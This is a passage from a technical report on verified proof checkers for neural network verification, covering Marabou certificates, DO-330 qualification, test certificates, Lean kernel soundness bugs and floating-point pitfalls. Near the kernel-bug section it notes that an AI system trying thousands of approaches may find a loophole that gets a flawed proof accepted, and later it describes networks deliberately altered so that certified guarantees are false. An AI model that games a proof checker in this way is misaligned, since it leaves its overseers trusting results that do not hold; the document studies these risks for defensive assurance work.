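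The team then proved that a ReLU split loses no solutions, because every solution satisfies the bounds of at least one of the two branches. They proved the same result for splits on a single variable, such as $x \le 0.5$ or $x \ge 0.5$, which the checker also accepts. The difference variable $a$ simplifies the proof, because setting it to zero expresses that the unit is active without adding an equation.

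The full theorem follows by induction on the tree. This induction is a machine-checked version of the argument that traces a supposed violation from the root to a leaf, but it does not cover lemmas.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only to well-formed certificates. For example, the equations and the lists of bounds must have matching lengths, and every ReLU split must refer to a constraint in the query. The program checks these conditions when it runs, so the user does not have to assume they hold.

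The bounds at the root are a more serious assumption, because Marabou calculates the bounds for the hidden neurons and the theorem takes them as given. Suppose the first weight in the worked example were 4 instead of 2. The input $x = 1$ would then give $h = 3$ and $y = 2$, which violates the property. If a bug made Marabou record $h \le 0.1$ at the root, the multipliers (0, 1, 0) would produce a contradiction without any split, since $h - x - y$ could be at most $0.1 - 0 - 0.25 = -0.15$. The checker would accept the certificate, and the theorem would still be true because no values satisfy the recorded bounds, but the verdict about the network would be false.

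A developer would therefore need another program to recalculate the starting bounds from the network file, or at least confirm that they are wide enough. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend the theorem to the original network and property, and eventually to properties written in the specification language Vehicle.

The other gap concerns lemmas. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) lists eight rules for tightening bounds with ReLU. The final version of the checker implements such rules, but the team has not proved them sound. The theorem therefore does not cover certificates that use these rules, and Marabou needs them to handle larger problems.

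Someone who relies on the theorem also has to trust Imandra, its arithmetic and the code that reads the JSON file.

### Checking times and network sizes

Desmartin and colleagues tested the final version on two sets of small networks that Marabou could solve quickly. They switched off the lemmas that the theorem does not cover and left out certificates of 5 MB or more, which excluded 17 collision-avoidance problems and 33 robot-navigation problems. Times are averages per problem.

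| | Collision avoidance | Robot navigation |
|---|---:|---:|
| ReLU neurons | 137 | 32 |
| Certificates checked | 276 | 180 |
| Solving with Marabou | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Marabou's own checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted all 456 certificates. The tests show that the Imandra checker works on real Marabou output, but exact arithmetic did not change the result in any of them.

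The Imandra checker took more than four times as long to check the proof as Marabou took to find it. Checking still took under half a minute, which is no obstacle for a small network, but it is usually expected to be faster than finding the proof. Desmartin and colleagues suggest that checking time may grow in proportion to Marabou's solving time, regardless of the network's size. They say this needs more study, and their two benchmarks are weak evidence for it because both had almost the same average solving time.

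Earlier versions were also slow. The 2023 program, compiled as ordinary OCaml, took about 150 times as long as the C++ checker on ACAS Xu certificates, though it finished every example in under 40 minutes. The 2024 version took about 106 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for Marabou's checker. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show whether the program became faster or slower.

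Desmartin and colleagues think the delay comes mainly from exact arithmetic and from storing vectors as plain lists, which are easy to reason about in a proof. To reach the hundredth entry of a list, the program has to step through the 99 before it. Lists also store every zero, and most entries are zero because each neuron's equation involves only the previous layer and the neuron's own variables. In 2023 the team tried a format that stores only the non-zero entries. It ran faster but was harder to verify, so they built the proofs on lists.

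The collision-avoidance network, with 137 ReLU neurons, appears to be the largest for which a checker with a finished correctness proof has accepted a case-splitting certificate. The ACAS Xu networks checked in 2023 have 300 neurons each, but the team had not yet proved the main theorem. The pruning method of Isac and colleagues deletes ReLU lemmas, so it would not have helped with the 2025 certificates, which had none. It could help a future version that covers them.

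### Exact arithmetic, rounding and a middle course

The rounding error that turns $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ into 0 in 32-bit arithmetic can also mislead a checker. Suppose the largest value of a leaf's combined expression is

$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24} - 0.5.$$

The exact result is 0.5, which is not below zero, so the multipliers prove nothing. A checker that adds from left to right with ordinary rounding gets −0.5 and accepts the leaf. With 64-bit numbers, the same error first appears at $2^{53}$, so only more extreme values cause it.

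Exact arithmetic removes this risk by storing each number as a fraction. The 32-bit version of 0.1 is exactly 13,421,773/134,217,728. Products of such fractions have more digits and take longer to calculate, but they stay fairly short because a Farkas check multiplies at most three stored numbers together (a multiplier, a coefficient and a bound). *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* proves that the time for an exact check grows only in proportion to the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions. This suggests that better data structures could recover much of the Imandra checker's lost speed without giving up exactness.

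Exact bound propagation is harder because each layer multiplies the previous result by another weight, so the numerators and denominators of the fractions can grow with network depth. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* proposes rewriting certificates in a standard, simplified form to keep them compact.

The check is also exact only for the numbers in the certificate file. If the program that wrote the file rounded the network's weights, the check would be exact for a slightly different network.

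Directed rounding is a compromise in which the processor rounds every result up when the checker needs an upper bound and down when it needs a lower one, rather than to the nearest available number. In the example, $2^{24} + 1$ becomes $2^{24} + 2$, the final result is 1.5, and the checker correctly rejects the leaf. However, it can also reject a valid leaf. If the last term were −1.5, the exact total would be −0.5, which proves the contradiction, but rounding up would give 0.5.

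A checker built this way must also allow for rounding in the coefficients. For each variable, it would calculate the coefficient twice, once rounded down and once rounded up, and use whichever combination of coefficient and bound gives the largest product. This takes several times as many operations as ordinary rounding, but each is a normal processor instruction. Its correctness proof would be harder than Imandra's because it would need a formal model of floating-point rounding.

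A developer could combine the two methods by checking every leaf with directed rounding and rechecking only the rejected ones in exact arithmetic. Marabou's checker already has a similar fallback that passes failed leaves to the solver cvc5. The exact check would accept a leaf whose multipliers are valid but whose margin is too small for rounded arithmetic. If the multipliers are wrong, the verifier or another solver still has to find a new proof.

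### Checkers for faster verifiers

The case-list checker in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* has handled networks of up to several thousand neurons, much larger than those Imandra's checker has handled. The paper reports more than 20,000 lines of code for verification tools and about 800 for the checker, but the 800 lines exclude Gurobi, which does the most complicated part of the check.

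Removing Gurobi from the trusted base would require a proof for every case. If a case fixes the phase of every neuron, only linear constraints remain and a Farkas vector is enough. If it leaves some neurons undecided, the problem still contains yes/no choices and may need its own smaller tree. A mixed-integer optimisation solver, which handles such choices, could write that tree, and a verified checker could then check it.

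*TorchLean* is designed for verifiers based on bound propagation. Its Lean code can calculate bounds only for small demonstration networks. For larger networks, it checks an outside verifier's bounds against its own formal definition of the network. That definition gives no result if a value is missing or the dimensions don't match, so the checker can't fill gaps with guessed values.

For the simplest kind of bound, Lean recalculates the interval and compares it with the verifier's bound. In the original worked example, $h$ and $x$ both lie between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts $y = h - x$ between −1 and 1. A certificate with the bound $y \le 1.2$ passes because that bound is looser than the one Lean calculated. The bound $y \le 0.25$ is true, but it fails unless the checker can confirm a stronger argument, such as one using the straight line above the ReLU curve.

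Recalculating plain intervals saves no work over computing them in Lean from the start. Certificates are more useful for the methods in α,β-CROWN, which search for the best slopes of the straight lines and incorporate the conditions from case splits. Finding good slopes takes a lot of computation, but the checker only needs to confirm that the chosen slopes give a valid bound.

### A verified program that needs no certificate

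For image robustness, a developer can avoid certificates by using a verified program to calculate the guarantee directly. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes one written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. For each pair of classes $i$ and $j$, the program calculates a number $L_{i,j}$ that limits how quickly the gap between their scores can change as the input changes. If the network assigns an input $x$ to class $i$, the result is safe against any change of size up to $\epsilon$ when

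$$f_i(x) - f_j(x) > \epsilon L_{i,j} \quad \text{for every other class } j.$$

Suppose the winning score is 5.0, the runner-up has 3.2 and the limit is 12. A change of size 0.1 can reduce the gap of 1.8 by at most 1.2, so the winner stays ahead of that class. A change of 0.2 could reduce it by up to 2.4, so the program cannot certify the result.

The Dafny program calculates the limits once and can then certify each new output with a few multiplications, even while the network is in use. The method comes from Leino and colleagues, who also train networks to have small limits. Their quick estimate of the limits is not guaranteed to be sound, so the program calculates its own after training.

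The disadvantage is that each limit has to hold everywhere, including where the network's scores change fastest. If a network was trained without regard to these limits, the condition may fail on many robust inputs. The method also covers only robustness, so it could not prove an ACAS Xu property about a whole range of encounters.

### Connections to other theorem provers

Desmartin and colleagues say their work could in principle be repeated in Isabelle, Lean, Rocq and similar systems. The Swansea railway team plans to add Farkas rules to its checker, which would be a step towards this in Rocq.

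Vehicle's developers hope to import the verifier's proofs into Isabelle, but this remains future work. In Isabelle, a user can prove that a whole system is safe on the assumption that its network satisfies a stated property. According to *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, importing the verifier's proof would replace that assumption with a fact that Isabelle had checked itself.

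The table compares the three programs that check certificates from a neural network verifier.

| Checker | What it reads | Arithmetic | What its authors have proved | Reported tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou's own, in C++ (Isac and colleagues) | Case tree with Farkas vectors and lemmas | Floating-point | Nothing about the code | ACAS Xu, 300 neurons: checking took about a third of the solving time |
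| Imandra (Desmartin and colleagues) | The same tree, from a JSON file | Exact | Farkas step and splits, but not lemmas or starting bounds | 137 neurons: 24.64 s on average |
| Case-list checker (*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*) | List of cases without multipliers | Gurobi's | An argument for the algorithm that assumes Gurobi is correct | 16 networks with up to several thousand neurons |

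## What must the checker itself satisfy?

To qualify a proof checker at TQL-5, a developer must meet 14 objectives, none of which requires knowing how the checker was written. TQL-4 also requires a detailed description of the checker's functions and tests of each one. At either level, the tests need to include damaged certificates as well as valid ones, because a program that accepted every file would pass a test with only valid certificates. A machine-checked proof of the checker's correctness covers more than tests can, but it relies on a proof assistant, and Lean, a leading one, had several serious bugs in 2026.

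### The 14 objectives at TQL-5

*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructs the reasoning behind DO-330 level by level. The table applies the study's account of TQL-5 to a proof checker.

| Group | Objectives | What the developer must do |
|---|---:|---|
| Operation | 6 | Establish the need for qualification and the level; define the operational requirements; show that they are correct; install the checker correctly; show that it complies with the requirements; show that it meets the project's needs |
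| Configuration management | 2 | Label every version of every item; keep an archive and make sure the project uses only authorised releases |
| Quality assurance | 2 | Have someone independent confirm that the work followed the approved plans, and carry out a conformity review |
| Certification liaison | 4 | Communicate with the authority; agree on the method of compliance; submit the evidence; assess the effect of known problems |

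The operational requirements matter most, since the tests can only be as good as the requirements they are based on. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1003 Tool Operational Requirements Validation* (2018), reviewers must confirm that the requirements cover the whole process that the tool replaces. A proof checker's requirements would fail this review if they covered only the arithmetic at the leaves, because correct arithmetic doesn't verify the network if a branch is missing or the certificate describes a different network.

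The project's certification plan must also cover the checker. The Forum's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020) lists what the plan must include: an overview of the tool and its interfaces, the qualification data to be produced, who is responsible for what, and any special considerations, including how the developer ensures that the tool is deterministic. A deterministic checker gives the same answer every time it reads the same files. Exact arithmetic makes this easy. A checker that adds rounded numbers on several processors at once may add them in a different order on each run, which can change its answer when a sum is close to zero.

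### Six sample operational requirements

The Kind 2 study wrote 82 operational requirements for its checker. For a checker that reads Marabou's case trees, these six would cover the central functions:

1. **Right problem.** The checker shall build the equations and starting bounds from the network and property files, and reject a certificate whose root differs from them.
2. **All cases.** The checker shall reject a certificate unless the branches at every split together cover every possible value.
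3. **Leaves.** At each leaf, the checker shall calculate the largest value of the combined expression in exact arithmetic, and reject the certificate unless that value is below zero.
4. **Tightened bounds.** The checker shall reject any bound that does not come from the root, a split, or a derivation that uses a listed rule.
5. **Incomplete evidence.** The checker shall not accept a certificate if a field is missing, a list has the wrong length, a step has no proof, or the checker runs out of time or memory.
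6. **Clear result.** The checker shall report which network, property and certificate it read, and use a return code for "accepted" that no other outcome shares.

The return code matters because another program will probably read the result. Kind 2's checker returns the same code whether or not the translation proof is present, so a script can easily treat partial evidence as complete.

### Tests with damaged certificates

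The two-leaf certificate from the worked example is a good starting point. Its multipliers are (0, 1, 0) at the leaf where the hidden unit is inactive and (1, 1, −1) at the leaf where it is active. The combined expression has a maximum of −0.25 at both leaves, so the checker should accept the certificate. The table shows how the checker should respond to various changes.

| Change to the certificate | Largest value | Expected answer |
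|---|---:|---|
| Remove the inactive leaf | none | Reject: nothing rules out $b \le 0$ |
| Active leaf: flip the last sign, giving (1, 1, 1) | 1.75 | Reject |
| Active leaf: double every multiplier, giving (2, 2, −2) | −0.5 | Accept |
| Active leaf: reverse every sign, giving (−1, −1, 1) | 2 | Reject |
| Active leaf: set every multiplier to zero | 0 | Reject |
| Inactive leaf: use (0, 1, 0.1) | −0.15 | Accept |
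| Inactive leaf: use (0, 1, −0.1) | −0.05 | Accept |
| Replace the tree with one leaf at the root, using (1, 1, −1) | 1.75 | Reject |
| The same single leaf, with $a \le 0$ asserted but not derived | −0.25 | Reject: the bound has no proof |
| Change the root's bound $y \ge 0.25$ to $y \ge 0.3$ | −0.3 | Reject: this proves a weaker property |

Not every change breaks the proof. Doubling the multipliers keeps it valid, because the negative number they produce doubles and stays negative. Flipping a sign usually makes a leaf invalid, but (0, 1, 0.1) and (0, 1, −0.1) are both valid. A script that flipped signs at random and counted every acceptance as a fault would therefore report faults in a correct checker, so the tester has to work out whether each altered certificate is still valid.

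What the checker must satisfy also depends on the proof format. Marabou's multipliers apply to equations, so Desmartin and colleagues allow them to have either sign. In the format of *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, multipliers apply to inequalities. A checker for that format must reject any negative multiplier, whatever the sum, because it would reverse the inequality.

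The all-zero vector is a particularly useful test because it produces a sum of exactly zero at every leaf of every certificate. A checker that mistakenly tests for "at most zero" instead of "below zero" would therefore accept any property.

A numerical tolerance has the same effect. Suppose a checker accepted sums of up to one billionth, to allow for rounding. The invalid single leaf at the root has a sum of 1.75. Dividing its multipliers by ten billion reduces the sum to 0.000000000175, which is within the tolerance. The same scaling works on any invalid vector, so the tolerance makes the checker unsound at every leaf, including those far from the borderline, unless the checker first rescales the multipliers to a standard size.

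For tightened bounds, however, a total of exactly zero is enough. To prove $h \ge 0.25$, the checker assumes the opposite, $h < 0.25$, and looks for a contradiction. With multipliers (0, 1, 0), it adds E2 to the known bounds on $x$ and $y$ and to the assumption:

$$(h - x - y) + (x - 0) + (y - 0.25) + (0.25 - h) = 0.$$

For any real solution, the first bracket is zero, the next two are zero or more, and the last is positive. The total would have to be positive, but it is zero, so the assumption is false. If the tester changes the claim to $h \ge 0.26$, the total becomes 0.01 and the checker must reject it.

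A second kind of damage affects the ReLU rule that follows, which derives $a \le 0$ from a positive lower bound on $h$. The bound $h \ge 0$ does not justify this step, because the output of an inactive unit is also zero. The checker should reject a certificate that derives $a \le 0$ from $h \ge 0$, even though its arithmetic is correct.

Whether the checker should accept a certificate sometimes depends on how the requirements are written, as well as on the mathematics. If the root contained $y \ge 0.2$ instead of $y \ge 0.25$, a valid proof would establish a stronger property than the developer needs. But the first sample requirement is for an exact match, so the checker should reject the certificate. A developer who preferred to accept stronger proofs would have to write the requirement differently. Similarly, an unproved bound that no leaf uses is logically harmless, but the fourth requirement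 excludes it.

### What TQL-4 adds

A checker needs TQL-4 if the developer uses its results to reduce other activities at software level A or B. Its operational requirements must then be complete, accurate, verifiable and consistent. DO-330 omits "verifiable" from its description of the matching activity, but the Forum's *FTP1044 Clarification of Objective 4* (2020) advises developers to include it. "The checker shall reject incorrect proofs" is not verifiable, because it doesn't define an incorrect proof. The sample requirement for leaves is verifiable, because a tester can calculate the sum by hand.

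The developer must also write a second, more detailed layer of tool requirements. For a proof checker, these might specify how it stores fractions, in what order it visits the tree, and which message it prints if a file ends too early. Holloway and Graydon list what the developer has to show about them:

- They comply with the operational requirements, and each one traces back to them.
- They are accurate, consistent and verifiable.
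- The algorithms are accurate.
- They define the computer environment, the response to errors and the instructions for users.

Tests must cover every tool requirement. If the program relies on a mechanism to keep several functions separate, the developer must show that the mechanism works. A program that only checks proofs avoids this task. TQL-4 also requires planning, controlled baselines, problem reports, change reviews and control of the environment. A research group that fixes bugs informally would have to start keeping records.

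Objectives for source code apply only at TQL-3 and stricter levels, which DO-178C never assigns to a verification tool. So even at TQL-4, a short program gets no direct credit for being readable.

### Independence from the verifier

The Forum's *FTP1041 Independence Meaning* (2024) explains that at DO-330's TQL-1 and TQL-2, the people who write the operational tests should not be the people who developed the tool. This rule does not apply at TQL-4 and TQL-5, so a checker's author may also write its tests at those levels. An author who wrongly believes that a zero sum closes a leaf will probably make the same mistake in the checker and in its tests. Having someone else write the tests from the published proof rules would take little effort.

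The checker's independence from the verifier matters more, because under DO-330's guidance, a developer who checks one tool with another should address common-cause errors. A checker for neural network proofs can share at least four things with the verifier.

Suppose a network file stores each layer's weights row by row, but the verifier and checker share a parser that reads them column by column. If every layer has the same number of neurons, the dimensions still match and neither program reports an error. The verifier then proves a property of the wrong network, and the checker confirms the proof.

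The developer could probably expose this mistake by running the original network on a few hundred inputs, using separate software, and substituting the results into the checker's equations. In the worked example, the input $x = 1$ gives $b = 1$, $h = 1$, $a = 0$ and $y = 0$, which satisfy E1 to E3. If the weights were wrongly arranged, the results would almost certainly not satisfy the equations. The same test can reveal starting bounds on hidden neurons that are too narrow, though it may miss a bound that only rare inputs exceed.

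If the verifier and checker share a solver or bound-propagation library, a bug in that library, like the one in auto_LiRPA, could both produce a faulty proof and cause the checker to accept it.

Isac and Katz helped develop both Marabou's proof production and the Imandra checker. The two programs use different languages, arithmetic and data structures, which reduces the risk of shared programming errors. These differences do less to prevent a shared misunderstanding of what a certificate should contain.

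If the specification contains an incorrect rule, two checkers may both implement it correctly. A machine-checked proof helps more with this problem than a second implementation. For example, two teams could each correctly program a rule that infers $a \le 0$ from $h \ge 0$, but nobody could prove that rule sound. In the 2024 version of their checker, Desmartin and colleagues used Imandra to prove automatically that each of Marabou's eight ReLU rules is sound on its own. The main theorem of the final version still does not cover certificates that use these rules.

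### What a machine-checked proof of the checker adds

Cordeiro and colleagues expect a proof checker to meet higher standards of reliability than the verifier, ideally with a proof that the checker is sound. Such a proof covers every certificate the checker could accept, whereas testing it on damaged certificates, even thousands of them, covers only a sample. No TQL-5 objective requires a soundness proof, and a developer who had one would still have to test the installed program. At TQL-4, the proof could serve as evidence that the algorithms are accurate.

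The proof is about the text of a program, but the project runs an executable file. Three things connect the two:

- **The kernel** is the part of a proof assistant that checks every finished proof. The rest of the proof assistant can search for proofs in any way it likes, much as a verifier can when a checker examines its certificates.
- **Code extraction** translates the proved program into an ordinary programming language. The Swansea railway checker depends on this step, but the Imandra checker does not.
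- **The compiler and libraries** turn that program into an executable and supply its arithmetic and file handling.

If the checker is at TQL-5, the proof assistant, extraction and compilation need no qualification. If the checker is at TQL-4, the proof assistant may need TQL-5. According to the DO-330 text quoted by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a tool that can insert an error into the checker needs the same level as the checker. Extraction and compilation would therefore both need TQL-4, unless the developer verifies their output.

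Testing the compiled checker against all its requirements is the obvious way to verify that output. The theorem rules out mistakes in the algorithm, but extraction, compilation or installation can still introduce faults, so the damaged certificates are useful tests even for a fully proved checker.

### Kernel bugs in 2026

A kernel bug could let someone "prove" a faulty checker correct. On 22 July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could exploit the bug to get any theorem accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible.

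A more serious bug became public three days later. According to the Lean developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, on 25 July. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers had a fix an hour later. The kernel had failed to check some parts of certain nested definitions.

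This bug also affected comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), an independent checker called nanoda did not have the same bug. It still accepted the same false theorem, because Kumar's proof was built to exploit a different bug in nanoda as well.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too. A bad proof can also appear checked without any bug in the kernel. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a flaw in the function that Lean uses to cut up strings. The security company used it to make Lean 4.33.1 display a nonsensical proof as checked.

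The risk that such bugs pose to a checker's correctness proof depends on who writes the proof. The July bugs involved unusual constructions that an engineer is unlikely to write by accident. An AI system that tries thousands of approaches until the kernel accepts one is more likely to find a loophole, whether or not anyone intended it. A developer who uses AI to write the proof should recheck it with an up-to-date second checker and have someone read the definitions and the final theorem.

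Lean's developers also maintain a public collection of tests for proof checkers, which includes deliberately false proofs. Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* is a 5,300-line proof of a contradiction that every checker should reject. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* lists results for an independent checker written from scratch, which gave the expected answer on 272 tests, a wrong answer on none and no answer on five. Developers of neural network checkers could share damaged certificates in the same way, so that each new bug leads to a test they can all use.

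### The French rules for proofs in Coq

*Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria* (2021), written by France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, with the French computing research institute Inria, sets out when ANSSI will rely on machine-checked proofs. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, and some developers submit proofs in Coq (now Rocq) as part of their evidence. The rules do not apply to aviation, but they are a practical list of what an assessor should examine in a proof about a checker.

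ANSSI considers the kernel central but not sufficient. Evaluators must also ask which parts of the displayed information the kernel checked. Coq normally loads its compiled library files without rechecking them, and an untrusted plug-in can alter data after the kernel has accepted it. Evaluators must therefore run a separate program, coqchk, on the compiled files and all their dependencies, and confirm that its output includes the main theorems. If coqchk finds an inconsistency, the related part of the evaluation fails.

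Other rules concern the version and the assumptions:

- Developers must identify the Coq version, and evaluators must compare it with a list of known critical bugs.
- Developers may not use commands that skip a proof or options that weaken the logic.
- Developers may use only the logical axioms in Coq's standard library, and must list them.
- Evaluators must use a Coq command that lists everything a key theorem assumes without proof.
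- Developers must show that their hypotheses can all be true together, since contradictory hypotheses would prove anything.

ANSSI also warns about definitions that accidentally describe nothing. Its example is a binary tree in which every node must have two subtrees, so no finite tree fits the definition. A proof checker's definition of a certificate could omit leaves in the same way. A theorem about "every certificate" would then be true but worthless, because no certificate would fit the definition. Checking that the definition accepts one real certificate would expose the mistake.

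### How the existing checkers compare

The table measures the three checkers for neural network certificates against the main sample requirements and the demand for independence.

| Demand | Marabou's own checker | Imandra checker | Case-list checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate from the verifier | No, part of Marabou | Yes, though some authors worked on both | Yes, but it relies on Gurobi, which some verifiers also use |
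| Builds the problem from the network and property | Compares the root with Marabou's own version | Takes Marabou's equations and starting bounds as given | Yes |
| Exact arithmetic at the leaves | No | Yes | No, relies on Gurobi |
| Checks tightened bounds | Yes | Yes, but the 2023 version let users skip this | Certificates contain none |
| Machine-checked proof | None | Leaves and splits | None |

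The Imandra checker comes closest, but its published tests don't show that it can reject a faulty certificate. It accepted every certificate in the 2024 tests and in the later ones, as would a program that always returned "accept". Marabou's checker has at least rejected some faulty leaves in practice.

To qualify the Imandra checker at TQL-5, a developer would need to add a program that builds the root from the network file, disable the option to skip lemmas if the chosen version has one, and run the checker on a set of damaged certificates. The developer would also have to write the operational requirements and configuration records from scratch. None of this requires new research, though the tests so far cover only small networks.

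## What does a valid certificate leave unproven?

Even with a perfect checker, an accepted certificate proves only that no values satisfy the equations and bounds at its root. An assessor would still ask whether the stated property expresses the requirement, whether the aircraft carries the same network, whether rounding could change the result, whether sensor readings stay within the input region, and what happened to the properties that have no certificate. Qualifying the verifier instead would leave most of these questions open, so the developer needs nearly the same extra evidence either way.

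### Does the property express the requirement?

Komendantskaya divides the safety argument for a system containing a neural network into three proofs. The first shows that the network satisfies a property stated in the network's scaled units. The second shows that this implies a property in real-world units, and the third shows that the real-world property makes the whole system safe. A certificate covers only the first proof.

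Her example is a car whose network controls the brakes as it approaches the car ahead. A car closing at speed $v$ and braking with deceleration $B$ needs a distance of $v^2/2B$ to avoid a collision. The network must brake at least that hard by the time the gap shrinks to this distance. At 20 metres per second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the distance is 40 metres.

The network takes inputs scaled to between −1 and 1. Suppose this range represents gaps of 0 to 200 metres, so that 40 metres becomes −0.6. If the engineer who writes the property assumes a range of 0 to 100 metres, 40 metres becomes −0.2, which is 80 metres on the network's scale. The certificate would be valid, but at this speed it would not cover gaps between 40 and 80 metres. The limit $v^2/2B$ is also a curve, and most verifiers accept only linear constraints, so someone has to cover the curved region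 with boxes. The proof doesn't cover any part of the region that the boxes miss.

The property file makes such mistakes hard to see. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a robustness property that fits on one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the field's standard property language. The user also has to negate the property by hand, and VNN-LIB has no formally defined meaning to check the result against. Vehicle and a similar language, CAISAR, let an engineer write a short version that a reviewer can read and generate the long file from it, but the generator then becomes part of the trusted base.

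A review of the property should therefore include tests as well as reading. The reviewer can compare the written requirement with the formal one on concrete situations just inside and just outside each limit. The reviewer should also confirm that the region contains at least one realistic input, because every property holds over an empty region. The team can also alter a network to break the requirement and confirm that the verifier reports a violation.

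A qualified verifier would have proved the same wrong property, and DO-333's review of the formal requirement applies either way.

### Is it the network that flies?

In the original example, the hidden unit computes $h = \max(0, 2x-1)$ and the output $y = h - x$ must stay below 0.25. Suppose the team retrains the network after the proof, and the deployed unit computes $\max(0, 2x-0.5)$. The certificate still contains the old equation E1, so a checker that takes its equations from the certificate, or from the old network file, still accepts the certificate. But at $x = 1$ the deployed unit returns 1.5, so the output is 0.5 and the property fails, as it does for every input from 0.75 upwards.

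A checker that builds its equations from the deployed weights would catch the change, because E1 becomes $2x - 0.5k - b = 0$. The inactive leaf still closes, since its proof does not use E1. At the active leaf, the multipliers (1, 1, −1) now give

$$x - 0.5k - y + a = 0.$$

The left side can reach $1 - 0.5 - 0.25 + 0 = 0.25$, which is not below zero, so the checker rejects the certificate.

To make sure that the checker reads the right weights, the developer can use a cryptographic hash. This is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes it. The procedure has three steps:

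1. The checker calculates the hash of the network file it read and reports it with the result.
2. The build process calculates the hash of the network file from which it generates the aircraft's code.
3. The release process compares the two and stops if they differ.

A hash shows that two programs read the same file, but not that they interpreted it the same way. If the checker and the build arrange the same weights differently, the hashes match but the networks differ. The developer can avoid this by using one trusted parser for both. A mistake in that parser would affect both networks equally, so the proof would still apply to the deployed one. The mistake might make the network perform badly, but ordinary tests should reveal that. The verifier can keep its own parser, because the checker rejects a proof about equations that differ from its own.

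The file may also change before it reaches the aircraft. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) exported two trained helicopter networks to ONNX, a common exchange format, but had to modify the files before any code generator would accept them. None of the open-source generators they considered supported the recurrent layers of one network, which estimates the aircraft's weight. The team rebuilt that network by hand in SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical software, and generated the code from the rebuilt version, which a hash of the ONNX file would not have covered.

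Valot and colleagues say it is unclear whether a converted model is equivalent to the original unless the converter is qualified or has enough service experience, or someone reviews both versions. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) calls such opaque conversion a blocking point for highly safety-critical uses. The developer should therefore check the certificate against the version of the model from which code is generated. A separate program could then read the weights from the executable and compare them with those in the checked version, much as Valex compares an executable with CompCert's assembly code.

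*TorchLean* removes one conversion by using a single description of the network both to run it and to check proofs about it. Its proofs do not cover code for graphics processors, and *TorchLean* explicitly assumes that this code agrees with the description.

When the weights are secret, a cryptographic commitment can take the place of the hash. It fixes the weights without revealing them, so the developer cannot later substitute others. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes PANDA, which proves robustness for the committed weights by checking the steps of CROWN, the bound-propagation method behind α,β-CROWN. For ReLU networks with 2.9 million parameters, PANDA took about four minutes to produce a proof and ten seconds to check it. The developer would still have to show that the installed weights match the commitment. The proofs also concern a version of the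 network with rounded integer weights, and the researchers tested the effect of that rounding but did not prove a limit on it.

Qualifying the verifier would cover how it reads the network file, but not what happens to the network afterwards.

### Does the proof survive rounding?

Marabou's certificates and α,β-CROWN's verdicts apply to exact real numbers, but deployed code usually rounds after each operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, $x/(|x|+1)$. Over the real numbers, this function always rises as $x$ rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but a slightly larger input of about 15.000003 gives a smaller output, about 0.93749994. A proof over the real numbers that SoftSign never decreases would be correct, but the 32-bit code would violate that property.

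In 2025, Szász and colleagues added a hidden part to a network that recognises handwritten digits, deliberately making its behaviour depend on the computer's arithmetic. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version was sensitive to the order in which the computer added numbers. On a graphics processor, its accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% when the software processed ten images at a time instead of one.

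The researchers then tried ten verifier configurations on 100 images, and all ten failed to account for the behaviour that depended on precision. Exact arithmetic in the verifier or the checker would not have helped, because the proof would still describe the idealised network.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined ordinary networks as well as altered ones. For three ordinary networks, he found pairs of inputs that contradicted the guarantees of the proved Dafny certifier, which uses exact arithmetic, but only for changes of about two millionths or less. At the standard change sizes of 0.141 to 0.3, he found no counterexample for any certified test image.

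Murray then altered the weights so that large numbers inside each network cancelled out, much as in $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$. Each network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and the certifier's assessment of it hardly changed, but some of the guarantees were false at the standard sizes. The last column of the table gives the number of false guarantees he found, a minimum because the search could miss some. The other columns give the share of test images certified for the unaltered networks.

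| Network | Exact arithmetic | With a rounding margin | With a tighter margin | False guarantees after altering the weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% | 24 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% | 370 |

Rounding is therefore a small risk at normal perturbation sizes if the developer trains the network honestly and uses 32-bit arithmetic. But a real-number proof that is valid for that network can also be valid for a sabotaged one, so the assessor needs separate evidence to tell them apart.

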